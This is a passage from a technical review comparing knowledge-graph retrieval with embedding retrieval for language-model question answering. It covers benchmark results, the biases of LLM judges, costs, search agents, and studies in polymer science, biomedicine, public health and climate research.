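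The better graph restored a lead of four points, mainly through comparison and temporal questions, but it made the model worse at abstaining. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped from 80.1% to 70.4%, which cancelled out the gains on other questions and left the overall score almost unchanged (69.0% to 68.7%). A graph with more entities and fuller descriptions may also produce a longer prompt, so some of the larger model's gain could again come from length.

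### Where the triples lose the answer

Triples alone did badly partly because many answers never entered the graph. The graphs GPT-4o-mini extracted contained 65.8% of the answer entities for HotpotQA and 65.5% for Natural Questions. The search then missed about as many answers as the extraction had. On Natural Questions, the retrieved triples included the answer only 32.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the passages that embedding retrieval found.

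Retrieving the source text along with the triples raised the figure to 61.5%, still well below the result for plain passages. The system reaches that text only through the triples it has found, so it cannot retrieve a passage if the model extracted nothing useful from it. HippoRAG 2 avoids this problem by giving every passage its own starting score.

Local search retrieved evidence containing the answer to only 42.2% of Natural Questions, yet its F1 was 63.0. Some answers may have used different words from the reference, but Llama could probably also produce many of them from its training. Global search had the answer in its evidence 83.3% of the time, but its F1 was only 54.5, so the model often failed to use the answer it was given. Scores on well-known questions like these depend on both retrieval and what the model learned in training, so a method that retrieves poorly can score almost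 as well as one that retrieves well.

### Medical guidelines and forgotten novels

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, tried to limit how much the model could answer from memory. Their benchmark, GraphRAG-Bench, has 4,076 questions about cancer treatment guidelines and little-known novels from before the 20th century. The questions range from single facts to creative tasks, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers.

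The accuracy score gives partial credit. Three quarters of it comes from comparing the statements in the answer with those in the reference answer, with penalties for both missing and extra statements. The other quarter is the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, so a wrong answer on the right subject still gets some credit.

| Task | Novels, embedding retrieval | Novels, HippoRAG 2 | Medicine, embedding retrieval | Medicine, HippoRAG 2 |
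|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 60.9 | 60.1 | 64.7 | 66.3 |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| Summaries | 51.3 | 64.1 | 65.8 | 63.1 |
| Creative tasks | 38.3 | 48.3 | 60.6 | 68.1 |

HippoRAG 2 was the best graph method on complex reasoning in both collections, beating embedding retrieval with a reranker by 10 points on the novels and 3 on the medical guidelines. Of the seven graph methods in the main comparison, five beat embedding retrieval on these questions for the novels, but only three did for the medical guidelines. Microsoft's local search scored 47.0 on the guidelines, more than 11 points below embedding retrieval.

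Longer prompts cannot explain HippoRAG 2's lead this time, since its prompts averaged 1,008 tokens on the novels, compared with 879 for embedding retrieval. The instructions for writing the answer might explain part of the lead, because Xiang and colleagues kept each system's default generation settings. On complex reasoning in medicine, HippoRAG 2 scored higher than embedding retrieval even though it retrieved less of the needed evidence (77.0% versus 86.5%). On the novels, the original HippoRAG retrieved far more of the evidence than embedding retrieval (87.9% versus 64.5%) but scored lower.

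HippoRAG 2 probably wrote shorter answers. On complex reasoning about the novels, its answers matched the reference wording about twice as closely as embedding retrieval's did. A short answer has fewer extra statements that could lose points, but it also leaves out more relevant facts. Xiang and colleagues measured evidence coverage, the share of relevant facts that appear in the answer, and in the medical summaries it was 46.1% for HippoRAG 2 and 78.5% for embedding retrieval. Embedding retrieval would better serve a doctor who wanted a complete list of treatment options, although its accuracy was only 2.7 points higher.

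The results for faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, cover only the creative tasks. On medicine, faithfulness was 36.7% for embedding retrieval, 58.8% for HippoRAG 2 and 78.8% for LightRAG, which retrieves entities and relations together with their neighbours. On the novels, HippoRAG 2 (49.8%) scored about the same as embedding retrieval (49.2%), while the original HippoRAG reached 71.5%. LightRAG's medical prompts averaged about 100,000 tokens, and a claim is more likely to be supported somewhere in 100,000 tokens than in 1,000. High faithfulness may therefore reflect how much text was retrieved as much as how carefully the model used it.

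Xiang and colleagues also report that embedding retrieval deteriorates as a collection grows while HippoRAG 2 stays stable, but the deterioration is probably the result of a copying error. They give embedding retrieval's score on complex reasoning about the novels as 58.6 with 56,000 tokens of text and 43.2 with 1.1 million. All four scores in the row for the small collection are identical to embedding retrieval's scores on the medical guidelines. Its score in the main test on the novels was 42.9, and with that figure the decline disappears. This test is therefore not good evidence of crowding, although the SciFact experiment with a million added passages showed that crowding is a real problem in very large collections.

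### Questions made from triples

The way Xiang and colleagues wrote their questions may favour graphs. GPT-4.1 extracted triples from the text, then wrote questions from them. For the novels, each reasoning question had to combine at least three triples, preferably ones not next to each other in the chain. A fact that GPT-4.1 failed to extract could not become a question, so the test leaves out some of the cases where a graph would do worst.

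The chains also produce questions that few readers would ask, such as "How did Hinze's agreement with Felicia relate to the perception of England's rulers?" A graph search can follow the chain that produced the question. A scientist's questions often depend on a dose, a condition or an exception, which triples tend to omit.

Some evidence suggests that this bias is limited. The single-fact questions also came from triples, and HippoRAG 2 had almost no advantage on them. A different model, GPT-4o-mini, built the graphs for the test, so the systems did not search the same triples that GPT-4.1 had used. HippoRAG 2 also led on HotpotQA, where people wrote the questions, but only by 3 points. That 3-point lead seems a better guide to ordinary multi-hop questions than the 10-point lead on the novels.

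### How grading can change the winner

Many graph studies have no reference answers and ask a language model to choose the better of two answers. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tested this method by running LightRAG twice on the same questions and having GPT-4o-mini pick the better answers. One run won 90% of the time because its answers came first in the prompt and were longer. Four other judge models also favored one run over the other.

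In answers of about 200 tokens, only 25 extra tokens could produce a gap of more than 50 percentage points in the win rate. Even after Zeng and colleagues had removed the effects of order and length, repeating the same comparison five times gave different winners.

Han and colleagues tested whether the order in which a judge sees two meeting summaries affects which one it prefers. They compared summaries from Microsoft's graph-based local search with summaries from embedding retrieval, and gave the judge each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the graph-based summary won.

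| Judge and criterion | Graph's summary first | Graph's summary second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, comprehensiveness | 97% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, diversity | 91% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, comprehensiveness | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4, diversity | 62% | 38% |

When GPT-4o judged comprehensiveness, it chose whichever summary came first by a wide margin, so the winner in a study that used only one order would have depended on which order it used. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to order, but order still decided its winner on diversity. Averaging the two orders gave more stable results. With global search, for example, GPT-5.4 chose the graph's summary 3% of the time for comprehensiveness and 57% of the time for diversity.

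This helps explain why Edge and colleagues, who designed GraphRAG, found that global search beat embedding retrieval, while Han and colleagues mostly found the reverse. Edge and colleagues also asked broad questions about a whole collection, which global search is meant for. Han and colleagues asked about particular people and events, and scored the summaries by their overlap with ones people had written. On the meetings, embedding retrieval scored 6.3 on shared word pairs and global search scored 3.2.

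Zeng and colleagues tried to remove the biases by rewriting the shorter answer to match the longer one, judging every pair in both orders, allowing ties and repeating the whole evaluation 25 times. LightRAG's developers had reported that it beat embedding retrieval on 66.7% of questions about agriculture, but under the new procedure it won 39.1%. Ties account for part of the drop, but embedding retrieval now won slightly more often than LightRAG. Fast-GraphRAG, which ranks its results with PageRank, did best overall, leading embedding retrieval by less than 8 points.

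The corrected test has weaknesses too. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers, and the 150 questions came from pieces of a graph together with their source text. The earlier method of writing questions was worse. It used summaries of a Harry Potter novel to produce questions about predicting box-office success, which no search of the novel could answer. None of the corrected test's criteria, which include directness and "empowerment", measures factual accuracy, so even with an unbiased judge the test could not show which method gives more accurate answers.

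Which method wins can also depend on how answers are scored against a reference answer. Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) used two measures in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*. One counts an answer as correct if the reference appears anywhere in it, and the other is F1, which penalises extra words. On Natural Questions, with a single search, the best graph method beat embedding retrieval by 1.7 points on the first measure but lost by 11.4 on F1. On HotpotQA, it led by 27.7 points on the first measure and 13.6 on F1. A long answer is more likely to include the right words, and the first measure does not penalise anything else in it, including false statements.

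### Choosing a method for each question, or using both

The two methods often succeed on different questions. With the smaller Llama, 13.6% of MultiHop-RAG questions were answered correctly only by local graph search, and 11.6% only by embedding retrieval. A router that always chose a method that answered correctly, when either method did, would score 80.6%, compared with 69.0% for the better single method. Some of this gain comes from chance, because two systems that guess on yes-or-no questions will disagree about half the time.

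Han and colleagues built a simple router that asks a language model whether each question is about facts or requires reasoning. It sends factual questions to embedding retrieval and the others to local graph search. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, this improved on the best single method by only 1.1% on MultiHop-RAG. Part of the difficulty is that a question's wording may not show how many facts the answer needs. "What should be fed to the bacteria?" looks like a request for one fact, but the PHBV answer needs two. *GraphRAG-Router* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a router that chooses among several graph methods and language models while keeping costs down.

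Putting both kinds of evidence in the prompt improved results by 6.4%, but it takes two searches and a prompt of roughly 13,000 tokens. Some of that improvement may come from the prompt's length, since extra length alone added about 5 points to embedding retrieval in the earlier test. For writing summaries, combining the evidence did about as well as embedding retrieval alone.

### Time, tokens and money

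Graph methods differ far more in how many tokens they use per question than in accuracy. The table lists the average prompt lengths Xiang and colleagues measured on the novels and the average tokens per question Zeng and colleagues measured on a set of textbooks.

| Method | Prompt length, novels | Tokens per question, textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding retrieval | 879 | 4,213 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1,008 | not tested |
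| Fast-GraphRAG | 4,204 | 16,529 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local | 38,707 | not tested |
| LightRAG | 100,832 | 19,650 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, global | 331,375 | 326,200 |

Zeng and colleagues do not specify which of Microsoft's searches they ran, but the figure fits global search. Xiang and colleagues contradict their own table elsewhere in their paper, putting LightRAG's prompts at about 10,000 tokens and global search's at up to 40,000. The textbook test supports the larger figure for global search, but the size of LightRAG's prompts remains uncertain.

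Methods that used more tokens were not always slower. Fast-GraphRAG took 8.8 seconds per answer on average, compared with 11.6 for embedding retrieval and 25.8 for Microsoft's method. In the test by Han and colleagues, local graph search was also faster than embedding retrieval (1,249 seconds compared with 1,724 on MultiHop-RAG). The search that returned triples took 14,434 seconds, mainly because it called a language model to expand the names in each question.

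Embedding retrieval has its clearest advantage in building the index. Indexing MultiHop-RAG took 135 seconds with embeddings, 5,560 seconds with Microsoft's graph and 7,702 seconds with the graph of plain triples. For one novel of about 56,000 tokens, HippoRAG 2 processed or wrote about six times that many tokens, and Microsoft's method about twelve times.

Building a graph is still inexpensive for a laboratory. Fan and colleagues paid $2.85 per million tokens of text to build HippoRAG 2's graph and $13.19 to build Microsoft's. At those rates, a collection of 1,000 papers with 10,000 tokens each would cost about $29 or $132. The larger expense may be rebuilding the graph to use a better model or to reflect substantial changes in the collection.

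HippoRAG 2 also uses extra tokens on every question, because it filters triples with a language model. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, it used 17.4 million tokens in total, compared with 4.9 million for embedding retrieval. It scored 52.5 overall, and embedding retrieval scored 51.1. That gain is worth the extra tokens only if the questions it does better on are important.

### Agents that search the text repeatedly

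An agent can search again for a fact that the first search missed, such as the feed passage for the PHBV question. It then links the feed to the melting point while answering, so nobody has to store that link in advance. *A-RAG* (2026) gives an agent three tools, none of which requires a graph: a keyword search, an embedding search, and a way to open a whole passage and its neighbours.

Fan and colleagues tested whether such agents make graphs unnecessary. They gave the same agents either an embedding index or one of five graph-based indexes. One agent, Search-o1, decides when to search. Another, GraphSearch, splits the question into smaller ones and checks the evidence for gaps. They trained a third agent to search using reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer, first with embeddings and then with whichever graph method did best.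 The model was Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. 2Wiki and MuSiQue are also sets of multi-hop questions.

| Set-up | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 19.0 / 46.7 | 35.5 / 62.6 | 21.0 / 48.0 | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 33.8 / 42.8 | 29.6 / 65.6 | 12.6 / 32.4 | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch | 38.2 / 58.6 | 47.4 / 79.9 | 13.3 / 55.3 | 31.6 |
| Trained agents | 35.8 / 53.4 | 33.6 / 66.3 | 14.4 / 40.8 | 25.6 |

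They conclude that repeated search narrows the gap between graphs and embeddings. It did so with Search-o1 and slightly with the trained agents, but GraphSearch helped graphs more than embeddings. On MuSiQue, every agent using embedding retrieval scored below a single embedding search.

These gaps are weak evidence about graphs, however, because the two sides did not search the same text. The embedding index covered all of Wikipedia as of 2018, whereas Fan and colleagues built the graphs only from the short contexts that come with the test questions. Those contexts contain the needed passages and relatively few others. With Search-o1 on HotpotQA, recall was nearly equal (79% for embeddings and 80% for HippoRAG 2), so distracting passages may have done more harm than failures to retrieve the right ones. Choosing the best of five graph methods for each test also biases the comparison in favor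 of graphs.

Han and colleagues tested repeated search more fairly by giving every method the same documents. The model alternated between reasoning and searching, which generally improved both kinds of retrieval. Embedding retrieval stayed ahead on Natural Questions, and the graph methods usually stayed ahead on MultiHop-RAG, except for Microsoft's local search, which did very badly on unanswerable questions when it could search repeatedly. This test did not match the prompts for length, so the graph methods' lead may again come partly from extra text.

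Nearly all the models that wrote answers in these tests are small or old by late-2026 standards. Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 all date from 2024, and even *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, an October 2026 paper on a similar text-searching agent, mostly uses GPT-4o-mini. Current frontier models are far better at planning long series of searches, which should help an agent that has only plain text to search.

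It is unclear how model size affects the gap between graphs and embeddings. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, the average gap shrank from 14.7 to 9.8 points when the trained agents grew from 3 to 7 billion parameters. But Xiang and colleagues found that HippoRAG 2's average lead on the medical questions grew from 1 point with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 5 points with the 14-billion version. A better model may need the graph less because it can find the links itself, or gain more from it because it can use the evidence better. None of these tests combined a current frontier model, the same documents for both methods and prompts of equal length, which a test would need to decide between these explanations.

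## Results in biomedicine, polymer science and other fields

Most of the tests in the previous section used news articles, novels or Wikipedia. Scientific papers are harder to search because they use several names for the same material and report its properties under different conditions. Gupta, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 1,028 papers about polyhydroxyalkanoates (PHAs), the family of bacterial plastics that includes PHBV, in *Retrieval Augmented Generation of Literature-derived Polymer Knowledge*.

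### Two searches of the same polymer papers

For embedding retrieval, Gupta and colleagues merged the papers' 44,609 paragraphs into 10,665 chunks, one for each subheading. This usually kept a synthesis step in the same chunk as the properties it produced. The program retrieves the eight chunks closest to the question.

For the graph, GPT-4o-mini extracted 390,864 triples, and a clustering program merged similar names into 36,757 entities. The program grouped names whose embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, whereas PrimeKG's builders required 0.98 and approved each merge by hand. As a result, ordinary PHB shares an entity with three-armed PHB, maleated PHB and PHB–Ag (a version with silver), although these are different materials. Gupta and colleagues count such merges as an improvement because merging connects more of the graph.

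To search the graph, the program matches terms in the question to triples by spelling and embedding similarity. A reranker then scores each triple against the question, and the best 300 go into the prompt. Gupta and colleagues call this "path re-ranking", but each path is a single triple, and their methods section describes no step that follows a link to a new node. The propionate triple in the PHBV question would have to match the question well enough by itself, as the feed passage must in embedding retrieval, but it has a better chance of being included because the prompt takes 300 triples.

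The researchers wrote 113 questions from the full texts of 21 of the papers. They first searched only those 21 papers, then all 1,028. Recall is the share of questions for which the search found the one paragraph the researchers expected. A domain expert scored each answer's accuracy as 1 if it was correct and complete, and 0 otherwise.

| Search and answering model | Recall, 21 papers | Accuracy, 21 papers | Recall, all papers | Accuracy, all papers |
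|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 99.1% | 93.8% | 97.3% |
| Graph, Llama-3.1-70B | 99.1% | 99.1% | 90.3% | 96.4% |
| Embeddings, GPT-4o-mini | 97.3% | 100% | 71.7% | 96.0% |
| Embeddings, Llama-3.1-70B | 97.3% | 100% | 71.7% | 96.0% |

On the small collection, embedding retrieval answered one more question correctly than the graph did. On the full collection, with GPT-4o-mini, the graph search found the expected paragraph for 106 questions and embedding retrieval for 81. That gap is far too large to be chance. The gap in accuracy is only one or two questions: 110 correct answers for the graph, and 108 or 109 for embeddings. (The published 96.0% falls between the two, so it cannot be a share of 113 answers each marked 0 or 1.)

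### Why better recall hardly changed the answers

Part of the recall gap comes from the different limits on how much each search could return. A chunk contains about four paragraphs on average, so eight chunks cover roughly 33 paragraphs. A paragraph yielded about nine triples on average, so 300 triples could come from as few as 34 paragraphs or as many as 300. If a paragraph counts as found when any of its triples is returned, the graph search may have covered several times as many paragraphs as the chunk search.

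The embedding search, however, gave the model more text. With GPT-4o-mini, each answer cost 2.6 times as much ($0.00184 versus $0.00070), mainly because the prompts were longer. A fairer test would have given each method the same number of source paragraphs or tokens.

GPT-4o-mini answered at least 27 questions correctly when embedding retrieval had not found the expected paragraph. Retrieved passages from other papers may have contained the same fact, since dozens of PHA papers report the melting point of PHB. Such passages count as misses when recall is calculated, and this happens more often as the collection grows. Irrelevant passages therefore probably caused only part of the decline in recall from 97.3% to 71.7%, and the rest came from equivalent passages, which do no harm. GPT-4o-mini may also have been able to answer some of the questions unaided, but Gupta and colleagues did not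 report its accuracy on them without retrieval.

The questions also barely tested the graph's supposed strength. Each had only one expected paragraph, so the recall measure could not represent the PHBV question, which needs two. The researchers had also developed and tuned both systems on the same 21 papers, so both systems' accuracy figures are probably somewhat high.

Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the graph is faster on the full collection holds for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. Llama took 24 seconds per question with the graph and 40 with embeddings, while GPT-4o-mini took 34 and 18, respectively.

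In a separate evaluation, one chemist scored five systems from 1 to 10, with half the points for content and half for citations. GPT-4o-mini with the graph and ChatGPT-5 with web search both averaged between 9 and 10, while embedding retrieval and Gemini with web search got moderate scores. The chemist preferred the graph system because its citations were precise and it readily abstained. This is some evidence for the graph, but ChatGPT-5 did as well without a polymer graph, and the scores reflect one person's judgement. The scoring was also probably not blind, because the chemist used an interface that displays either paragraphs or triples.

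### A cited melting point that is about 100 °C too high

Gupta and colleagues also published three pairs of answers comparing embedding retrieval with the graph. Embedding retrieval gave more detail about acidic and alkaline conditions in its answer on how PHB breaks down in water. The graph gave a longer, better organised list of the difficulties of making low-density foams from another bioplastic.

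The third question was how the properties of P(3HB) and P(4HB) differ. P(3HB) is ordinary PHB, while P(4HB) is made of 4-hydroxybutyrate units. The graph system replied that it had too little information to compare them. The embedding system gave a full comparison with citations, including a melting point of about 164 °C for P(4HB). Gupta and colleagues judged that embedding retrieval "outperformed" the graph here because it supplied numerical values.

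Two reviews of these plastics contradict the most important figures: *Poly(4-Hydroxybutyrate)* by Utsunomia, Ren and Zinn (2020), and the review by García and colleagues that supplied the *Salinivibrio* data.

| Property of P(4HB) | Embedding system's answer | Utsunomia and colleagues | García and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting point | about 164 °C | 60 °C | 54 °C |
| Glass transition (where it turns from glassy to rubbery) | 3 °C | −51 °C | −49 °C |
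| Stretch before breaking | 100% | about 1,000% | 100% |

The system was right that P(4HB) melts at a lower temperature than P(3HB), which melts at about 180 °C, but it gave the difference as 16 °C instead of about 120 °C. A grader who checked only which polymer melts at the lower temperature would miss the error. Surgeons use P(4HB) in sutures and implants, and anyone who relied on the answer might expect a P(4HB) suture to survive steam sterilisation at 121 °C, which would melt it.

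The figure may be the melting point of a copolymer. García and colleagues explain that adding 4HB units to P(3HB) steadily lowers its melting point, so a plastic with a small share of 4HB could plausibly melt at 164 °C. The model's answer was false in either case, but it was unfaithful to its source if the passage it used described such a plastic, and faithful if the cited paper gives 164 °C for pure P(4HB).

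The 100% stretch probably comes from the literature, since García and colleagues give the same figure and nearly the same description of a malleable plastic as strong as polyethylene. They call this stretch exceptional, which would be odd for 100%, so a zero may have been dropped somewhere, and better retrieval cannot correct an error like that.

Gupta and colleagues do not state whether this question was one of the 113. If it was, and the expert marked it as they described, the embedding system scored 1 for a false answer and the graph system scored 0 for abstaining. Correcting that mark would lower the embedding system's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, compared with a gap of 1.3 points between the methods. Giving partial credit for abstention would widen the gap further. The example shows that an expert comparing systems can reward a detailed, cited answer without anyone checking its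 numbers, but it doesn't show that graphs are generally safer.

The graph-based system failed differently, by giving no answer for the melting point of P(4HB). A collection of a thousand PHA papers almost certainly contains that value, so extraction or search must have lost it. The loose merging of entities may be the cause, since "P(3HB)" and "P(4HB)" differ by one character and could easily have been combined.

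### Asking 61 biomedical databases at once

In biomedicine, systems can draw on curated databases instead of extracting triples from papers. *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks* (Joy and Su, 2026) describes BTE-RAG, which gets its facts from BioThings Explorer. This service queries 61 databases and joins the results into one graph, so new entries can become available without anyone rebuilding a central copy.

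One question posed to BTE-RAG is which gene matters most in how a certain drug treats a certain disease. BTE-RAG retrieves the genes linked to the drug and, separately, the genes linked to the disease. Each search takes only one step. BTE-RAG then writes the links as sentences, such as "drug X inhibits gene Y", and the language model combines the two sets of links to pick a gene.

Joy and Su used DrugMechDB, a database in which experts have recorded step by step how drugs work, to write 798 questions about genes, 201 about metabolites and 842 about drugs. They also used an existing test, GeneTuring, which asks for a gene related to a disease. For genes, an answer had to match the reference exactly. For metabolites and drugs, the table gives the share of answers whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the reference.

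| Question asks for | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with BTE-RAG | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with BTE-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene related to a disease (GeneTuring) | 33% | 77% | 56% | 80% |
| Gene behind a drug's effect | 51.0% | 75.8% | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| Metabolite that a drug affects | 13.9% | 25.4% | 14.9% | 26.4% |
| Drug that acts on a given process | 13.1% | 13.7% | 15.3% | 17.1% |

Retrieval produced large, statistically significant gains on the gene questions. The weaker model gained more, as expected if the stronger one could already answer more of the questions without retrieval. Across the 798 gene questions, retrieval corrected 119 of GPT-4o's wrong answers but made 49 of its correct answers wrong.

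The abstract reports increases of 82% and 77% in close matches on metabolites, but from a very low base. About three quarters of the answers were still not close matches. BTE-RAG had no reliable benefit on drugs. Many drugs can treat the same disease through the same process, but the answer key lists only one, so a low similarity score may often mean that the model named a different correct drug.

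Joy and Su examined the cases in which retrieval made GPT-4o-mini's answers worse. In most of them, either the databases lacked a needed link or the search returned the right item along with many less specific ones. Discarding irrelevant sentences may help with the second problem, but a fixed cut-off suits some types of question much better than others. On metabolite questions, the gain from retrieval remained even when they discarded 90% of the evidence, whereas on drug questions, discarding more than 40% removed the small gain.

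Retrieval was easier than it would be in practice because the questions came with their drugs and diseases already matched to database identifiers, so BTE-RAG avoided the entity-linking errors described earlier. In a separate check, GPT-3.5 extracted all the needed names from 89% to 99% of the questions, depending on the question set, but Joy and Su did not run the full system with this extraction step.

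None of these results compares a graph with embedding retrieval. The only other retrieval system in the study was GeneGPT, which has a language model call the web services of a US government biology database. On the 798 gene questions, it scored between 37% and 45%, lower than both models scored without retrieval, so outscoring it proves little. An embedding search over sentences from the same 61 databases would have been a much more informative baseline.

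### Combined evidence in public health

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MEGA-RAG*, combined the two kinds of evidence. Their system searches research papers and World Health Organization documents by embedding and by keyword, and looks up triples in a medical knowledge graph. It drafts several answers and compares them with each other and with the evidence. If the answers disagree, it writes a clarifying question and searches again.

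The test had 890 yes-or-no questions on public health. MEGA-RAG and the systems in the first two rows of the table all used Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The last two columns divide the wrong answers by type.

| System | Accuracy | Wrongly answered "yes" | Wrongly answered "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 66.7% | 224 | 72 |
| Plain retrieval | 62.8% | 121 | 210 |
| MEGA-RAG | 79.1% | 114 | 71 |

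Plain retrieval made the model less accurate. One reason may be that Xu and colleagues excluded passages containing the reference answers from the searchable collection, to keep the answers from leaking into the test. The search was therefore likely to return distracting passages that were on the right topic but lacked the answer. Plain retrieval might work better with an ordinary collection, in which some documents contain the answer.

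Plain retrieval also scored hardly better than a program that always answered "yes". The error counts and the published precision and recall imply that "yes" was the right answer to 552 of the 890 questions, so such a program would have scored 62%.

By the same calculation, MEGA-RAG's figures imply that "yes" was the right answer to only about 419 questions. This number should be the same for all three systems, since they supposedly answered the same questions. Either MEGA-RAG was tested on different questions or some of the published figures are wrong, and in both cases its 16-point lead over plain retrieval is unreliable.

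Even if MEGA-RAG's lead is real, it is unknown how much of it comes from the graph. MEGA-RAG also differs from plain retrieval in its sources, keyword search, reranking, multiple drafts and second search, and Xu and colleagues did not report results for a version that lacked only the graph. The reduction of more than 40% in hallucinations that they report appears to be the 44% drop in wrong answers, from 331 with plain retrieval to 185 with MEGA-RAG. Compared with the model alone, the drop was 37.5%.

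### Two strong claims from medicine

Ali, Taha and Morsey used an ontology and a knowledge graph to answer clinical questions in a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics*. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) reports that their system reached 98% accuracy, compared with 37% for ChatGPT-4, and reduced hallucination from 63% to 1.7%.

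The accuracy and hallucination rates are probably a single finding, because "hallucination" here seems to mean any wrong answer. ChatGPT-4's 37% and 63% add up to 100%, and the new system's 98% and 1.7% nearly do.

Tuan and Sanyal cite the result as evidence that an ontology's structure works better than unstructured retrieval. The figures they quote don't support that, because the baseline is ChatGPT-4, not embedding retrieval. The 61-point gain could come entirely from the clinical facts, whatever form they were in.

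*The Anatomy of a Trustworthy AI Answer* (Singh and Chinapla Bharamappa, 2025), a symposium paper, compared graph retrieval with embedding retrieval in a medical setting. According to the abstract, embedding retrieval produced "a convincing but untraceable story", while the graph gave a factually correct answer with evidence that a reader could verify. The abstract doesn't report scores or the number of questions, so it adds very little to the case for graphs.

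Knowledge graphs also have only a limited advantage in traceability. Embedding systems such as *Lit2Vec* can cite their sources, so readers can check an answer against the original wording. A triple shows more clearly which fact the system used, but readers still have to trust the extraction or check the source text. The P(4HB) answer contained an error even though it had citations.

The biomedical tests in earlier sections are also inconclusive. OA-RAG's ontology made almost no difference on medical questions, HippoRAG 2 had only a small lead on complex questions about cancer guidelines, and the rare-disease study did not test embedding retrieval of its papers.

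### Pesticide papers, where embeddings did better

Health Canada's pesticide regulator needs to search research on pesticide and herbicide ingredients, including their effects on wildlife. For *Enhancing Scientific Literature Chatbots with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, its staff built an embedding index and a graph from the same papers, then had GPT-4o-mini answer questions using each separately and both together.

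GPT-4o-mini also wrote the questions, 500 about single papers and 60 about the whole database. People then removed questions with irrelevant source passages or incomplete reference answers. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity compares the embeddings of the answer and the reference answer.

| Search | Faithfulness, single paper | Faithfulness, database | Similarity, single paper | Similarity, database |
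|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.670 | 0.651 |
| Graph | 0.785 | 0.761 | 0.654 | 0.633 |
| Both | 0.845 | 0.834 | 0.687 | 0.662 |

Answers from the graph were less faithful to their evidence in both tests. The difference on single papers is statistically clear, since more than 400 questions remained after the removals. About 50 remained in the database test, and the difference there is still unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02, treating the two sets of answers as independent). A likely cause is the system's default limit of ten triples per chunk of text. When the triples left out part of an answer, the model may have supplied that part from its training, which would lower its faithfulness.

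The similarity scores for embeddings and the graph differ too little to mean much. The scores measure how closely answers followed their evidence, but a wrong dose may barely change them, so the study does not show which answers were more often true.

The paper concludes that combining the methods works best, but adding the graph to embedding retrieval raised faithfulness by only 0.004, which hardly justifies building a graph. It also describes the graph's answers as more logically coherent, but neither measure tests coherence. The questions may have favoured embeddings, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them from passages of text. GraphRAG-Bench has the opposite bias, because its questions came from triples.

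### Amazon climate research

*Beyond Vector Search* (Naiff, Alves and Pinto, 2026) compares two versions of a Portuguese-language chatbot for research on the Amazon climate. The first used embedding retrieval, and the later version also searched summaries of clusters in a graph. The later version improved the relevance of the retrieved material by 160% and its recall by 177%.

But the researchers changed nearly everything else at the same time:

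| Component | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | An older model | A multilingual model that supports Portuguese |
| Reranker | An older model | A newer multilingual model |
| Passage length | Up to 1,000 characters | Up to 1,350 characters |
| Results given to the model | 2 | 5 |
| Extra content | None | Article titles and descriptions of figures |
| Graph summaries | No | Yes |

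The second version could give the model more than three times as much text, which alone should raise recall considerably. The new encoder may have mattered just as much, because the program had translated all the papers into Portuguese before indexing them. The new reranker also ranks passages and graph summaries together, so the top five results for a question could all be ordinary passages. Naiff and colleagues do not report how many results came from the graph.

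The scientists who had written five of the papers supplied only 22 test questions, three to six for each paper. Each question concerned one paper, so the test had little to do with the researchers' main argument for graphs, which is that they connect ideas across papers.

Seven language models graded the answers, and all gave the second version a median correctness below 0.40, even though most judged that it had retrieved most of the needed evidence. Most also rated the answers slightly less faithful than before, with scores falling from about 0.90 to 0.80. Better retrieval evidently didn't solve the main problem, which may lie with the small model that wrote the answers (gpt-oss-20b) or with the graders. It is hard to tell which without grades from a human expert.

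*Integrated Multimodal AI System for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning, Object Sensing, and Damage Analysis* (2026) describes a cleaner set-up for an engineering system, in which the embedding index and the graph are built from the same chunks. The graph search follows links and retrieves the chunks attached to the nodes it reaches, so the model still gets the original text. The graph version won about twice as often as the embedding version. This result is encouraging for designs that keep the source text, but a count of wins doesn't show how many answers were correct, or whether the losing answers were wrong or just less complete.

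### The comparisons side by side

Results in the table give the graph or combined system first and the baseline second.

| Study and field | Source of the graph | Baseline | Questions | Grader | Result | Same content for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, polymers | Extracted from papers | Embedding retrieval | 113 | One expert | Accuracy 97.3% and 96.0% | Yes, but in different amounts |
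| *Enhancing Scientific Literature Chatbots with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, pesticides | Extracted from papers | Embedding retrieval | 500 and 60, before removals | Automatic scores | Faithfulness 0.761 and 0.830 on the database | Yes |
| Naiff and colleagues, climate | Extracted from papers | Embedding retrieval with other settings | 22 | Seven language models | Recall up 177%, median correctness below 0.40 | Same papers, but the graph version had added content |
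| Joy and Su, biomedicine | 61 curated databases | Model alone; GeneGPT | 798, 201 and 842 | Exact match or similarity | Accuracy on genes 78.6% and 69.8% (GPT-4o alone) | No |
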